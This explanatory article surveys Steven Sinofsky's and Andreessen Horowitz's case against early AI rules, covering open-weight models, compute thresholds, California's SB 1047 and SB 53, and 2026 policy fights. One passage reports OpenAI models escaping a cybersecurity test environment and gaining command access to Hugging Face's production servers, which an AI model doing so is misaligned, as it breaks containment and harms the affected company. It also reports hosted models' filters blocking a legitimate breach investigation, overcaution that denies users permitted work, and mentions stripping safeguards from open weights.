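# Steven Sinofsky's defense of open-weight AI models and startups against regulation

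## Sinofsky, open-weight models and the rules in dispute

Steven Sinofsky is an American software executive and investor who has argued since 2023 that early rules for artificial intelligence (AI) protect large companies and threaten models that anyone can download. He joined Microsoft as an engineer in 1989, served as technical assistant to Bill Gates, rose to run Office and moved to Windows in 2006. He was president of the Windows division from July 2009 until he resigned in November 2012, a period that included the success of Windows 7 and the failure of Windows 8. Silicon Republic's *Microsoft’s former Windows chief Sinofsky joins Silicon Valley’s top venture capital firm* (2013) reported his move to Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, where he became a board partner. In CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz*, he said he would represent the firm on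 the boards of companies it had funded, but not as "a full-time member of the firm". The firm's profile page, *Steven Sinofsky*, still lists him as a board partner.

Most of his writing on regulation appears in *Hardcore Software*, a newsletter he began in 2021 as a serial memoir of the personal computer industry. By September 2026 it had reached its 243rd installment, an essay on the US government's history of controlling technology.

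Andreessen Horowitz manages more than $100 billion and makes money when the startups it backs grow. Many of those startups build products on AI models, so their costs fall when a capable model is free and rise when a rule adds legal expenses. The firm also led an early funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Its interests are mixed, since it has also held shares in OpenAI, but it has a financial stake in how governments treat open models. Sinofsky's role is to represent the firm on boards.

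### What an open-weight model is

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The numbers that govern those calculations are the model's weights, or parameters. The initial weights produce useless outputs, so the developer trains the model by running it on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve.

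Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers. Users send text in and get text back, and the developer can log the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what users can do with the downloaded weights. They can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, with far less money and skill than building one takes. They can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards, then share the altered copy. And they can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, who then cannot see what they are doing.

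In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, was investigating a break-in to its systems and needed to feed real attack commands to an AI model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the safety filters on the leading hosted models blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analyzed more than 17,000 logged events in hours.

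A developer cannot take back a released model, because anyone who has the files can keep sharing them after the developer deletes them from a distribution site. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut off. NTIA notes a partial exception for large or heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centers, where a legal demand to stop has more effect than it would on someone's laptop.

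People often loosely call these models "open source". Open-source software comes with the code its programmers wrote, which anyone may use, change and share. The developer of an open-weight model may keep the training data and training code private, and may attach a license that forbids some uses. Someone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

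### Licensing, liability and compute thresholds

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs official permission before it trains a model or releases one, for example by posting the weights.

A liability regime lets developers release models freely and settles afterward who pays for any harm. If a company posts a model and a stranger removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, a liability rule determines whether the hospital can recover its losses from the company as well as from the stranger. That question is awkward for open weights because the company has no way to watch or stop the stranger.

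Either regime can use a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, most often 10^26. A common approximation of a model's total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, so a model with one trillion parameters crosses 10^26 at about 17 trillion tokens. Legislators like the figure because a developer can work it out before training begins, but it only indirectly measures what the model can do.

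### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, powerful general models with potentially dangerous uses. Each company had to describe its training plans, say who owned the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model.

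Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The duty gave the government information but no power to refuse a training run or a release. Within the week, Sinofsky argued in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* that the order was premature and a case of regulatory capture, meaning that incumbents had shaped it to their advantage.

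Section 4.6 of the executive order required a public consultation on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and a report to the president. NTIA ran the inquiry, received 332 comments and published its findings in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open release adds to that already posed by closed models and other existing technology. NTIA concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring for risks without restricting the open models then available. The full report included restrictions on access among the possible later steps.

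President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Open-model developers fought hardest against a state bill, California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

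The duties would have begun before training. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, developers would have had to adopt safety and security protocols, build in the ability to shut the model down, assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, all subject to outside audit. Inside Global Tech adds that each developer would have had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and disclose its protocols to the public and the state attorney general. *SB 1047* would also have barred a developer from making a model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

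Two definitions mattered most for open weights. The shutdown duty applied only to models that the developer still controlled, which excluded copies on other people's machines. The ban on risky releases also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that other people had fine-tuned below the threshold. A developer therefore had to consider how others might modify its weights before posting them.

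Only the attorney general could sue over these duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

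SB 1047 would not have required a developer to get a license or any other approval before releasing a model. The developer would have judged its own model against the standard of reasonable care, and the state could have sued if it disagreed.

The entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message, he criticized the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones in risky settings could be just as dangerous.

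A year later to the day, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower successor, SB 53. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, which are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They must also publish a transparency report for each model they release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. According to the same analysis, the bill sets no standard for the content of these disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the shutdown duty, the two provisions that most burdened open-weight models.

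### The events of 2026

The White House planned a May 21 signing ceremony for a new AI executive order but called it off. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several technology executives had objected to the draft. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government's proposed review window shrank from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order on June 2.

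The final text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), drops the compute threshold. Agencies must build a classified test of how well models carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order has no provision specifically on open weights.

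The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government was not relying on consent alone. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

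By then the argument had turned to China. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. The company released the weights ten days later. Caixin Global describes K3 as the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so few individuals own a machine that could run the model, though any company can copy it.

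Between those two dates, US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends a commercial model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers as training examples, without access to the model's weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged on July 22 that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. China's commerce ministry replied that the charges had no basis in fact or law.

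It is uncertain how much distillation contributed to K3's performance. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think distillation could account for it, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers its effect overstated. In September, three US security agencies formally made the accusation and extended it to six Chinese companies (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026).

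The dispute over copying quickly became a dispute over open weights themselves. An industry letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for mandatory safety testing of frontier models. Beijing was reportedly considering limiting exports of Chinese companies' open-weight models. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

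### US legislation in December 2026

No federal statute requires a license to train or release an AI model, and none restricts posting model weights in general. The binding rules on frontier developers come from the states, chiefly California and New York, and Congress has been considering whether to override them. In June the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. It appears to be the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Congressional Research Service says covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models.

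Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would bear the burden of proof, whereas a licensing regime would put it on the developer. Safety advocates called the text weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, in wording that the company conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

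Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and will inherit whatever work the current Congress leaves unfinished. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026).

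## Sinofsky's argument against early AI rules

Sinofsky first took up AI regulation in May 2023, in *Regulating AI* (Sinofsky, 2023). He discussed the precautionary principle, the view that governments should restrict a technology until someone shows it to be safe enough. He asked whether the alarm about AI reflected a new risk or "simply a desire to finally declare those worries real". His essay on Biden's executive order, published that autumn, is longer and angrier, and it mixes checkable claims about history with guesses about motive.

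In part of his 2023 essay, Sinofsky objects to executive orders in general, not only those on AI, because they leave no record of debate and the next president can undo them. Trump did revoke the AI order in January 2025. Sinofsky compares building a product under such rules to working under the constant threat of a reorganization. He says people who think AI is an urgent danger should make their case through the legislature. After the essay appeared, California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, so his objection to executive orders does not apply to that bill. His July 2026 essay on AI in law schools does not mention the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, rather than Sinofsky, made much of the detailed case against licensing and liability.

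### Rules before products

Sinofsky asks readers to imagine that officials in the 1970s had capped the speed of microprocessors because they feared electronic calculators would outperform mathematicians, or had limited the number of computers on a network because they feared the internet. He says neither happened, because the government of the time "regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have".

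This history is too simple, because American officials came close to treating computers as munitions when it came to exports. Sinofsky writes that they would have loved to do so but fortunately did not. The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and by the 1990s American export rules set speed limits, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996, selling a machine above 2,000 to a military buyer in China or Russia required a license. By 2002 the limit was 190,000. Between those years, Apple ran an advertisement in which tanks surrounded its Power Mac G4, a desktop fast enough to fall under the controls.

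Those rules governed where a computer could go, but no American law limited how fast a computer a company could build and sell at home, so a narrower version of the claim is still true. a16z's policy statement, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes only that narrower claim, saying that no single law regulates how computers are built.

Sinofsky's best example is his old employer, Microsoft, which began its Trustworthy Computing security program about twenty years into the life of the PC, when its engineers knew from experience what went wrong. He argues that a 1990 law requiring security patches for software would have demanded something nobody could reliably do. He is probably right about 1990, but the wait was expensive for other people. Code Red, Nimda and SQL Slammer were worms that spread through insecure Microsoft software. In Lawfare, a veteran of the response to them cites an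 estimate that such worms caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars, and credits companies and policymakers with pushing Microsoft to improve its security.

The British technology journalist Ian Betteridge wrote a reply, which Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I* quotes. Betteridge calls the idea that innovation is always good a Silicon Valley myth. He says that nobody gets a permit to run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, and that someone who does experimental chemistry in a garage will be breaking the law. He accepts that such rules stifle innovation but considers them justified. Pixel Envy adds that a reader can dislike the order's mechanism and still want guardrails, and that the term "AI" is too vague for one answer to fit everything from chatbots to facial recognition.

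Sinofsky also uses the nuclear example, but to argue the opposite. He says the country has plenty of warheads and few power plants because the government chose that outcome. The two writers disagree about whether AI is more like a spreadsheet, whose mistakes users learn to catch, or a reactor, where the first serious accident is too harmful to be an acceptable way to learn. Neither argues for his comparison at length. Engineers could calculate many of a reactor's hazards in advance, but in 2023 nobody could do that for a language model. Bronwyn Howell makes a related point in AEI's interview *Regulating AI*, where she describes the precautionary principle as release with guardrails, which presumes that someone knows which harms to guard against. The difficulty of predicting harms is a good reason to hold off on detailed technical standards, but a poor reason to reject a duty to report test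 results, since reporting is one way to find out what the harms are. That duty was the main requirement for developers in the 2023 order.

Sinofsky's premise that has aged worst is "We simply have no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". It was doubtful even then, because OpenAI had sold subscriptions to ChatGPT since February 2023, and Sinofsky himself mentions AI products "in market less than a year" a few sentences earlier. By July 2026 there were concrete problems. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, chained together several zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws that a software maker does not know about or has not patched. The models escaped the test environment and gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Because this happened during testing,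 a policy of waiting for problems in the market would not have protected Hugging Face.

### Existing law and the cost of special treatment

Sinofsky holds that existing regulation already covers every use of AI. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis cannot escape liability by blaming the computer, and a lender who discriminates breaks the law whether or not software is involved. In his view, singling out AI adds no protection and gives professions an excuse to avoid the technology, insurers a reason to raise rates, and plaintiffs' lawyers a new source of lawsuits.

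He also attacks the order's definition of AI, which it took from a 2020 law written to fund research. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human-defined objectives. He points out that this would include a 1981 spreadsheet that took stock quotes over a modem and issued buy and sell advice. The criticism is fair, but it is less serious because the definition alone did not trigger duties for developers. The reporting duty depended on the much narrower compute threshold.

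The insurance prediction is hard to confirm. In an interview that EconoFact (2026) published in April, the guest said that insurers' actuarial models are based on cars with drivers and systems without much AI. Most insurers had not excluded AI from their general liability policies, though a couple had, and they had seen few claims. On this account, insurers are uneasy because they lack data on losses, and they would lack it even if there were no AI laws.

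Sinofsky used driverless cars as an example of what special treatment does. He wrote that there was "absolutely no doubt" that they were safer than human drivers and no doubt that the owner was responsible, but that San Francisco had still put up barriers and given them special blame. Days earlier, California had suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless car subsidiary. One of Cruise's cars had hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about twenty feet while pulling over. The state said that Cruise had withheld video of the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation.

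His claim about safety lacked evidence when he made it, but Waymo, the leading operator of driverless cars, has since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over comparable distances. Waymo built much of that record in California under state permits, which may have slowed the service but did not prevent it from succeeding. The state still intervenes, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways after several of the company's cars drove into a construction closure.

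Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which fits Sinofsky's view that rules favor giants. But the expense of developing a driverless car for more than a decade before it earns much could explain this equally well. Even General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Responsibility was also less settled than Sinofsky thought. California police could not write a moving-violation ticket for a car with no driver until July 2026, when a new state law took effect that lets officers send a notice to the company.

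### Numbers written into law

Sinofsky objects to the compute threshold as an engineer. He imagines a regulator of early spreadsheets who notices that the largest have 255 rows and concludes that more would be too complex for humans to understand. The limit came from the way software of the period stored numbers, and it was soon obsolete. He thinks programmers would have worked around such a rule anyway, and that a hard-coded limit only pushes innovation in another direction. He says he has "no idea" where the 10^26 figure came from, but guesses that companies that testified before Congress picked a number that would not affect their own plans.

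Computer export controls support Sinofsky's point that such limits quickly become outdated. Officials had to raise the limit on computing speed nearly a hundredfold in six years because ordinary desktop computers kept exceeding it.

The AI threshold has become outdated in the opposite way. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, so a frontier model trained with fewer operations needs no transparency report under that law.

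Sinofsky was right that the threshold would become outdated, but he expected it to obstruct new work, and instead powerful models fall below it. A critic could take the same evidence as a reason to regulate more, by testing what models can do. Trump moved in that direction in 2026, when his order replaced the threshold with a classified test of cyber capability.

### IBM's database rules

The essay centers on an imagined case in which officials in the 1970s fear databases that could hold more knowledge than any person and retrieve it instantly. They let IBM build large databases but limit the size of everyone else's. A smaller company may exceed the limit only if it submits to rules so burdensome that it can never raise enough money to compete. IBM also helped write the rules, so it starts ahead and knows all the officials.

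In 1970, IBM researcher Edgar Codd published the relational model, which stores data in linked tables. IBM, which already sold a different kind of database, was slow to turn the idea into a product. A startup now called Oracle shipped a commercial version in 1979, two years before IBM did. Sinofsky's imagined rule could have held Oracle back, because the startup would have needed to go through IBM's permission system to sell a database based on IBM's research.

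But the government of that period did intervene in the market. The Justice Department sued IBM, the incumbent, for monopolization in 1969 and pursued the case until 1982. In 1969 IBM also began to price software separately from hardware, partly because of antitrust pressure, and this helped startups by opening a market for independent software companies.

The analogy to the 2023 order fails on the size limit, which in the imagined case binds small companies and exempts IBM. The order's reporting rule for models applied to anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, including the largest companies, and did not apply to startups below that threshold. The order also required reports, whereas the database rule amounts to a license.

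Sinofsky argued that the order was only a start. He called words such as "safe and secure" springboards for further regulation, and considered it "a safe bet" that by the order's deadlines of 100, 180 or 270 days agencies would send the White House many recommendations to curtail AI. But the inquiry that mattered most for open models, which NTIA completed about nine months after the order, advised against restricting the open-weight models then available.

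Sinofsky calls the order's last part the clearest proof of regulatory capture. It names 29 senior officials with a role in overseeing AI, and he argues that only the largest companies could deal with 29 departments or telephone the deputy chief of staff who chairs the group. But the officials were members of a White House council that coordinated the agencies. A developer above the threshold reported to the Commerce Department and did not need 29 approvals. Some of the agencies had their own powers over AI in fields such as health or lending, so the number has some relevance, but it greatly overstates the paperwork.

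Sinofsky's argument that compliance burdens small companies most is stronger. He points out that new software companies already struggle with SOC 2, an audit of security controls, and with federal rules on information security and health privacy. But the SOC 2 example weakens his case against regulation, because SOC 2 is an accounting profession standard that customers demand and no government imposes. He likes that the order eases immigration for AI specialists, but says this also favors large companies because they have the staff to word job openings so that they qualify, and startups do not.

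Sinofsky also says that incumbents want to thwart open source. He offers no document or named company in support, only the inference that those who gain from a rule probably asked for it. In July 2026 companies had to take a public position. Microsoft, the incumbent he once worked for, posted the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on its website. Masnick and Ho report on the technology blog Techdirt that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, but that OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic did not sign. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its reply that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", alongside its call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Masnick and Ho were unpersuaded and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

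The signatories had commercial reasons too. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* explains the letter by an old rule of technology strategy, that a company gains when the products people use alongside its own become cheap. The signatories included Nvidia, whose chips run models, Microsoft, whose products use them, and Andreessen Horowitz. What a company sells therefore predicts its position on open weights better than its size does. Companies that depend on selling access to their own closed models were the slowest to sign.

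### The encryption precedent

The order listed risks such as help with biological weapons and automated hacking. Sinofsky grants that these are legitimate concerns but says that even inferior language models and the internet already do all these things. He wonders how an encyclopedia would have survived the same test. This argument is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere in the essay that AI "hardly works as intended". His main point is that the government used the same language in the 1990s to "temporarily ban encryption".

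Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home, so "ban" is too strong. The government restricted exports, and for years it generally allowed mass-market products to be sold abroad only with short, weak keys. According to Discourse Magazine, in 1993 the Clinton administration unveiled the Clipper chip, encryption hardware that the National Security Agency had designed with a back door for surveillance, and planned to use export controls to persuade manufacturers to adopt it. The chip failed, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits. Back doors came up again in 2010, when the FBI hinted at making them mandatory. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then drew up the list that Dissent (2014) reposted in *Nine Epic Failures of Regulating Cryptography*.

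The law on publication is the useful part of the precedent for open-weight models. Under the export rules, officials let the book *Applied Cryptography* leave the country but refused a license for a disk with the same code. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, which Sinofsky recalls as the kind of absurdity the AI order was inadvertently moving toward. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

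Free-speech protection for source code may not extend to model weights. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody reads a trillion weights for that purpose. A court could decide that a file of weights is closer to a machine than to a text. It could also protect the weights as speech but find the government's security interest strong enough to justify restricting them, a possibility that the *Junger* court left open. Sinofsky is right that there are "decidedly 'free speech' issues in play", and he does not claim to know how a court would resolve them.

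The closest modern parallel came in June 2026 and involved a closed model. Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences* quotes a Wall Street Journal article on a Commerce Department rule that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models without a license. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. No order could have switched off a model whose weights were already on other people's machines. Supporters of open models see this as a protection for users, while opponents see it as the reason to be careful before releasing a model.

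### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the University of Chicago Law School barred phones and laptops from first-year classes as part of its AI strategy. Sinofsky (2026), in *Banning AI in Law School*, compares this to 1982, when Harvard Law School banned computers from exams after two students brought 25-pound portables. At Cornell the next year, he needed a dean's permission to write on his own computer. Within a few years students everywhere used computers, and he writes that "reality rolled right over" the experiment the university had set up to study them.

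The essay keeps most of Sinofsky's 2023 argument. It says that incumbents use "preemptive regulation" to slow the adoption of technology, and that AI is "already a governed and regulated technology", subject to the law of liability, copyright, civil rights and antitrust. His view of the timing has changed. In 2023 he argued that it was too early for rules because there were no products, but in 2026 he argues that "you can't put it back in a bottle" because people are already using them. He would reply that rules become appropriate when someone demonstrates harm, and he does say that expressing concern "does not replace the need to demonstrate harm". But he never says how much harm would be enough, and without that threshold his two positions on timing leave no point at which a new rule would be appropriate.

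Sinofsky sets a high bar for regulation, as his treatment of one known harm shows. Courts had found citations or quotations invented by AI in just over 1,000 cases, which he compares with about 65 million new cases a year. This comparison understates the problem, because most of those 65 million cases involve no AI-written brief, and the 1,000 are only the ones that a judge noticed.

Sinofsky also says that "no one is confused about accountability", even for AI agents, since an agent runs as someone within an organization. OpenAI's models that escaped the same month were a harder case. A company ran them, so a plaintiff would know whom to sue. But the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and it is unclear who intended a break-in that the models devised during a test.

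Sinofsky has also extended his free-speech argument from publishing models, which it covered in 2023, to using them. He argues that controlling information tools is "akin to controlling expression". He calls the link between AI and free expression "irrefutable" in one passage, but in another he more accurately calls it an assertion, "and that is all it is".

Twelve days later, and one day after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model, Sinofsky published *Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*. In the subtitle, he dismisses the calls for government intervention as "short-sighted and technically weak". In 2023 he had to guess who was lobbying, but this time Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that had pressed the government to act, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,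 described the solution as ultimately technical. Both companies are far younger than Microsoft, which had sided with the defenders of open weights.

On July 27 a16z released an interview titled *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn’t Need New Rules Yet*. According to a16z's summary, Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate before they understand the technology, that open source has historically sped up innovation, and that existing laws "may already address many of the risks". This is softer than the 2023 claim that existing law covers every use, though the wording is a16z's. A second interview is titled *AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate*. Sinofsky had already complained about language in June 2025, when he wrote that treating AI as human had been bad for the field.

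He returned to it on August 30 in *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, whose subtitle says that AI changes the speed and scale of computer security but not its fundamental nature. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency took a similar view of that autumn's AI-assisted attacks, calling them faster and cheaper rather than novel. Speed and scale can still matter for policy, because a defense that depends on people installing patches within a month fails if attackers need only a day to exploit the flaw.

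The September essay, *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*, takes up a side argument from 2023. Its subtitle links the government's control of technology to its abuse, with encryption as an example. In 2023 Sinofsky complained that official disapproval had held back commercial face recognition while the government kept using it at airports. By July 2026 he had turned this complaint into a test. If only the government will use a technology before everyone else may, he expects it to serve control or oppression first.

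Events that year gave Sinofsky better evidence than he had in 2023. Before the June license rule, the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a release. In *Brad Smith*, Stan (2026) reported that Microsoft's president had complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. Sinofsky had criticized Biden's order for making decisions without debate or a clear legal basis, and these events showed the same faults in a more severe form. They also complicate his argument, because officials restricted the models even though Congress had passed no licensing law. A statute with defined limits would have given Anthropic a legal basis for objecting.

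## The Andreessen Horowitz agenda and the evidence on startups

Sinofsky argues mainly from the history of computing. Andreessen Horowitz holds similar views, but it also has a legislative program and campaign money to promote them. In July 2024 it published the Little Tech agenda. "Little Tech" is the firm's name for startups as a political interest separate from the largest technology companies.

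Two of the firm's policy staff explained the agenda in a16z's 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs, asked how five people in a garage could comply with rules designed for companies with a thousand compliance staff. Matt Perault, who runs AI policy, said many of the firm's startups have no general counsel, so nobody speaks for them when lawmakers add another disclosure requirement to a bill.

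### What the firm asks for

The firm's central demand is that governments regulate the use of AI, not its development. Prosecutors and regulators would pursue anyone who used a model to defraud, discriminate or break into a computer, but companies could build and publish models freely. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, compares this to the law on malware. Writing malware is not a crime in itself, because security testers use the same techniques, but using it to compromise other people's computers is.

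The firm wants Congress, rather than the states, to govern how companies build models. States would still punish harmful conduct within their borders, including under criminal and consumer protection law. The firm's reasons include the cost of following fifty sets of rules and the reach of state laws beyond their borders. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A developer that posts weights cannot control where people run them, so the bill could have covered a company with no connection to New York.

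The firm also rejects licensing. Like Sinofsky, McCune uses nuclear power as a warning. By his count the United States has gained two or three new plants in the 50 years since it set up its licensing system.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, set out the firm's demands for open models. They want government agencies to consider open models when buying software, and public money for research and for computing power that startups can use. They oppose bans and "bans in disguise", meaning rules that an open developer cannot follow, such as a duty to revoke a user's license, which is impossible because open-source licenses are irrevocable. They also say that open developers should not be liable when someone else misuses their models.

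The firm accepts some regulation. McCune said he could not think of a case in which it was arguing for no regulation. Ramaswamy would support new laws where existing ones leave a gap, as long as the new laws apply to every technology. The April 2026 paper says that when lawmakers require disclosures, the duty should usually fall on whoever did the original training. Such a duty regulates development, so the firm accepts some rules that its slogan would exclude.

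Sinofsky goes further than the firm on existing law. He wrote in his 2023 essay that it already covered every use of AI, while Ramaswamy allows that it may have gaps. Sinofsky has also shown less interest than the firm in government help for startups, such as paying for computing power.

In November 2024 the firm's founders and Microsoft's chief executive and president issued a joint statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They said that governments should regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, including the cost of paperwork to startups. They also asked for protection of open source and for copyright law that lets machines learn from published data. The copyright request weakens the claim that existing law is enough, since they were asking for a favorable reading of one of the laws that already applies.

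The alliance was also a quick change of position for the firm. Earlier that year, two of its members had written in The Wall Street Journal that the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open source and deter startups. They quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the executives who favored stronger controls, and within months Smith co-authored the joint statement.

### Money and investments

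The firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. McCune said the industry was catching up with the effective altruism movement, whose donors had spent much more over ten years on groups that warn about AI. On the other side, Anthropic doubled its spending in 2026 through a political committee that favors regulation, according to Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*.

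The industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's analysis. Transformer also judged that AI was the deciding issue in few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore better evidence of the limits of the industry's money than of voters' views on open models.

In 2024 the firm's funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Besides Mistral, the firm led early funding rounds for Black Forest Labs, which releases open image models, and Thinking Machines, which has also released open weights. The April 2026 paper quotes Ben Brooks on the burden SB 1047 would have put on open developers. The passage notes that he now runs public policy at Black Forest Labs, but not that the firm is an investor there. His argument may still be right, but he is not independent of the firm.

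### The dispute over SB 1047

On July 1, 2024, Senator Scott Wiener wrote to the firm and to Y Combinator, a program that funds and trains new startups, to rebut their criticism of his bill. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) complained that neither had proposed a realistic alternative. a16z (2024) replied on August 2 with seven objections but no replacement wording. The legislature amended the bill later that month, so neither letter describes the final version.

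Wiener said that the bill did not cover startups because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm answered that many AI startups had raised more than that. Both arguments were imprecise. Raising $100 million is different from spending it on training one model, but a well-funded startup could spend that much on one, and the bill did not exempt new companies.

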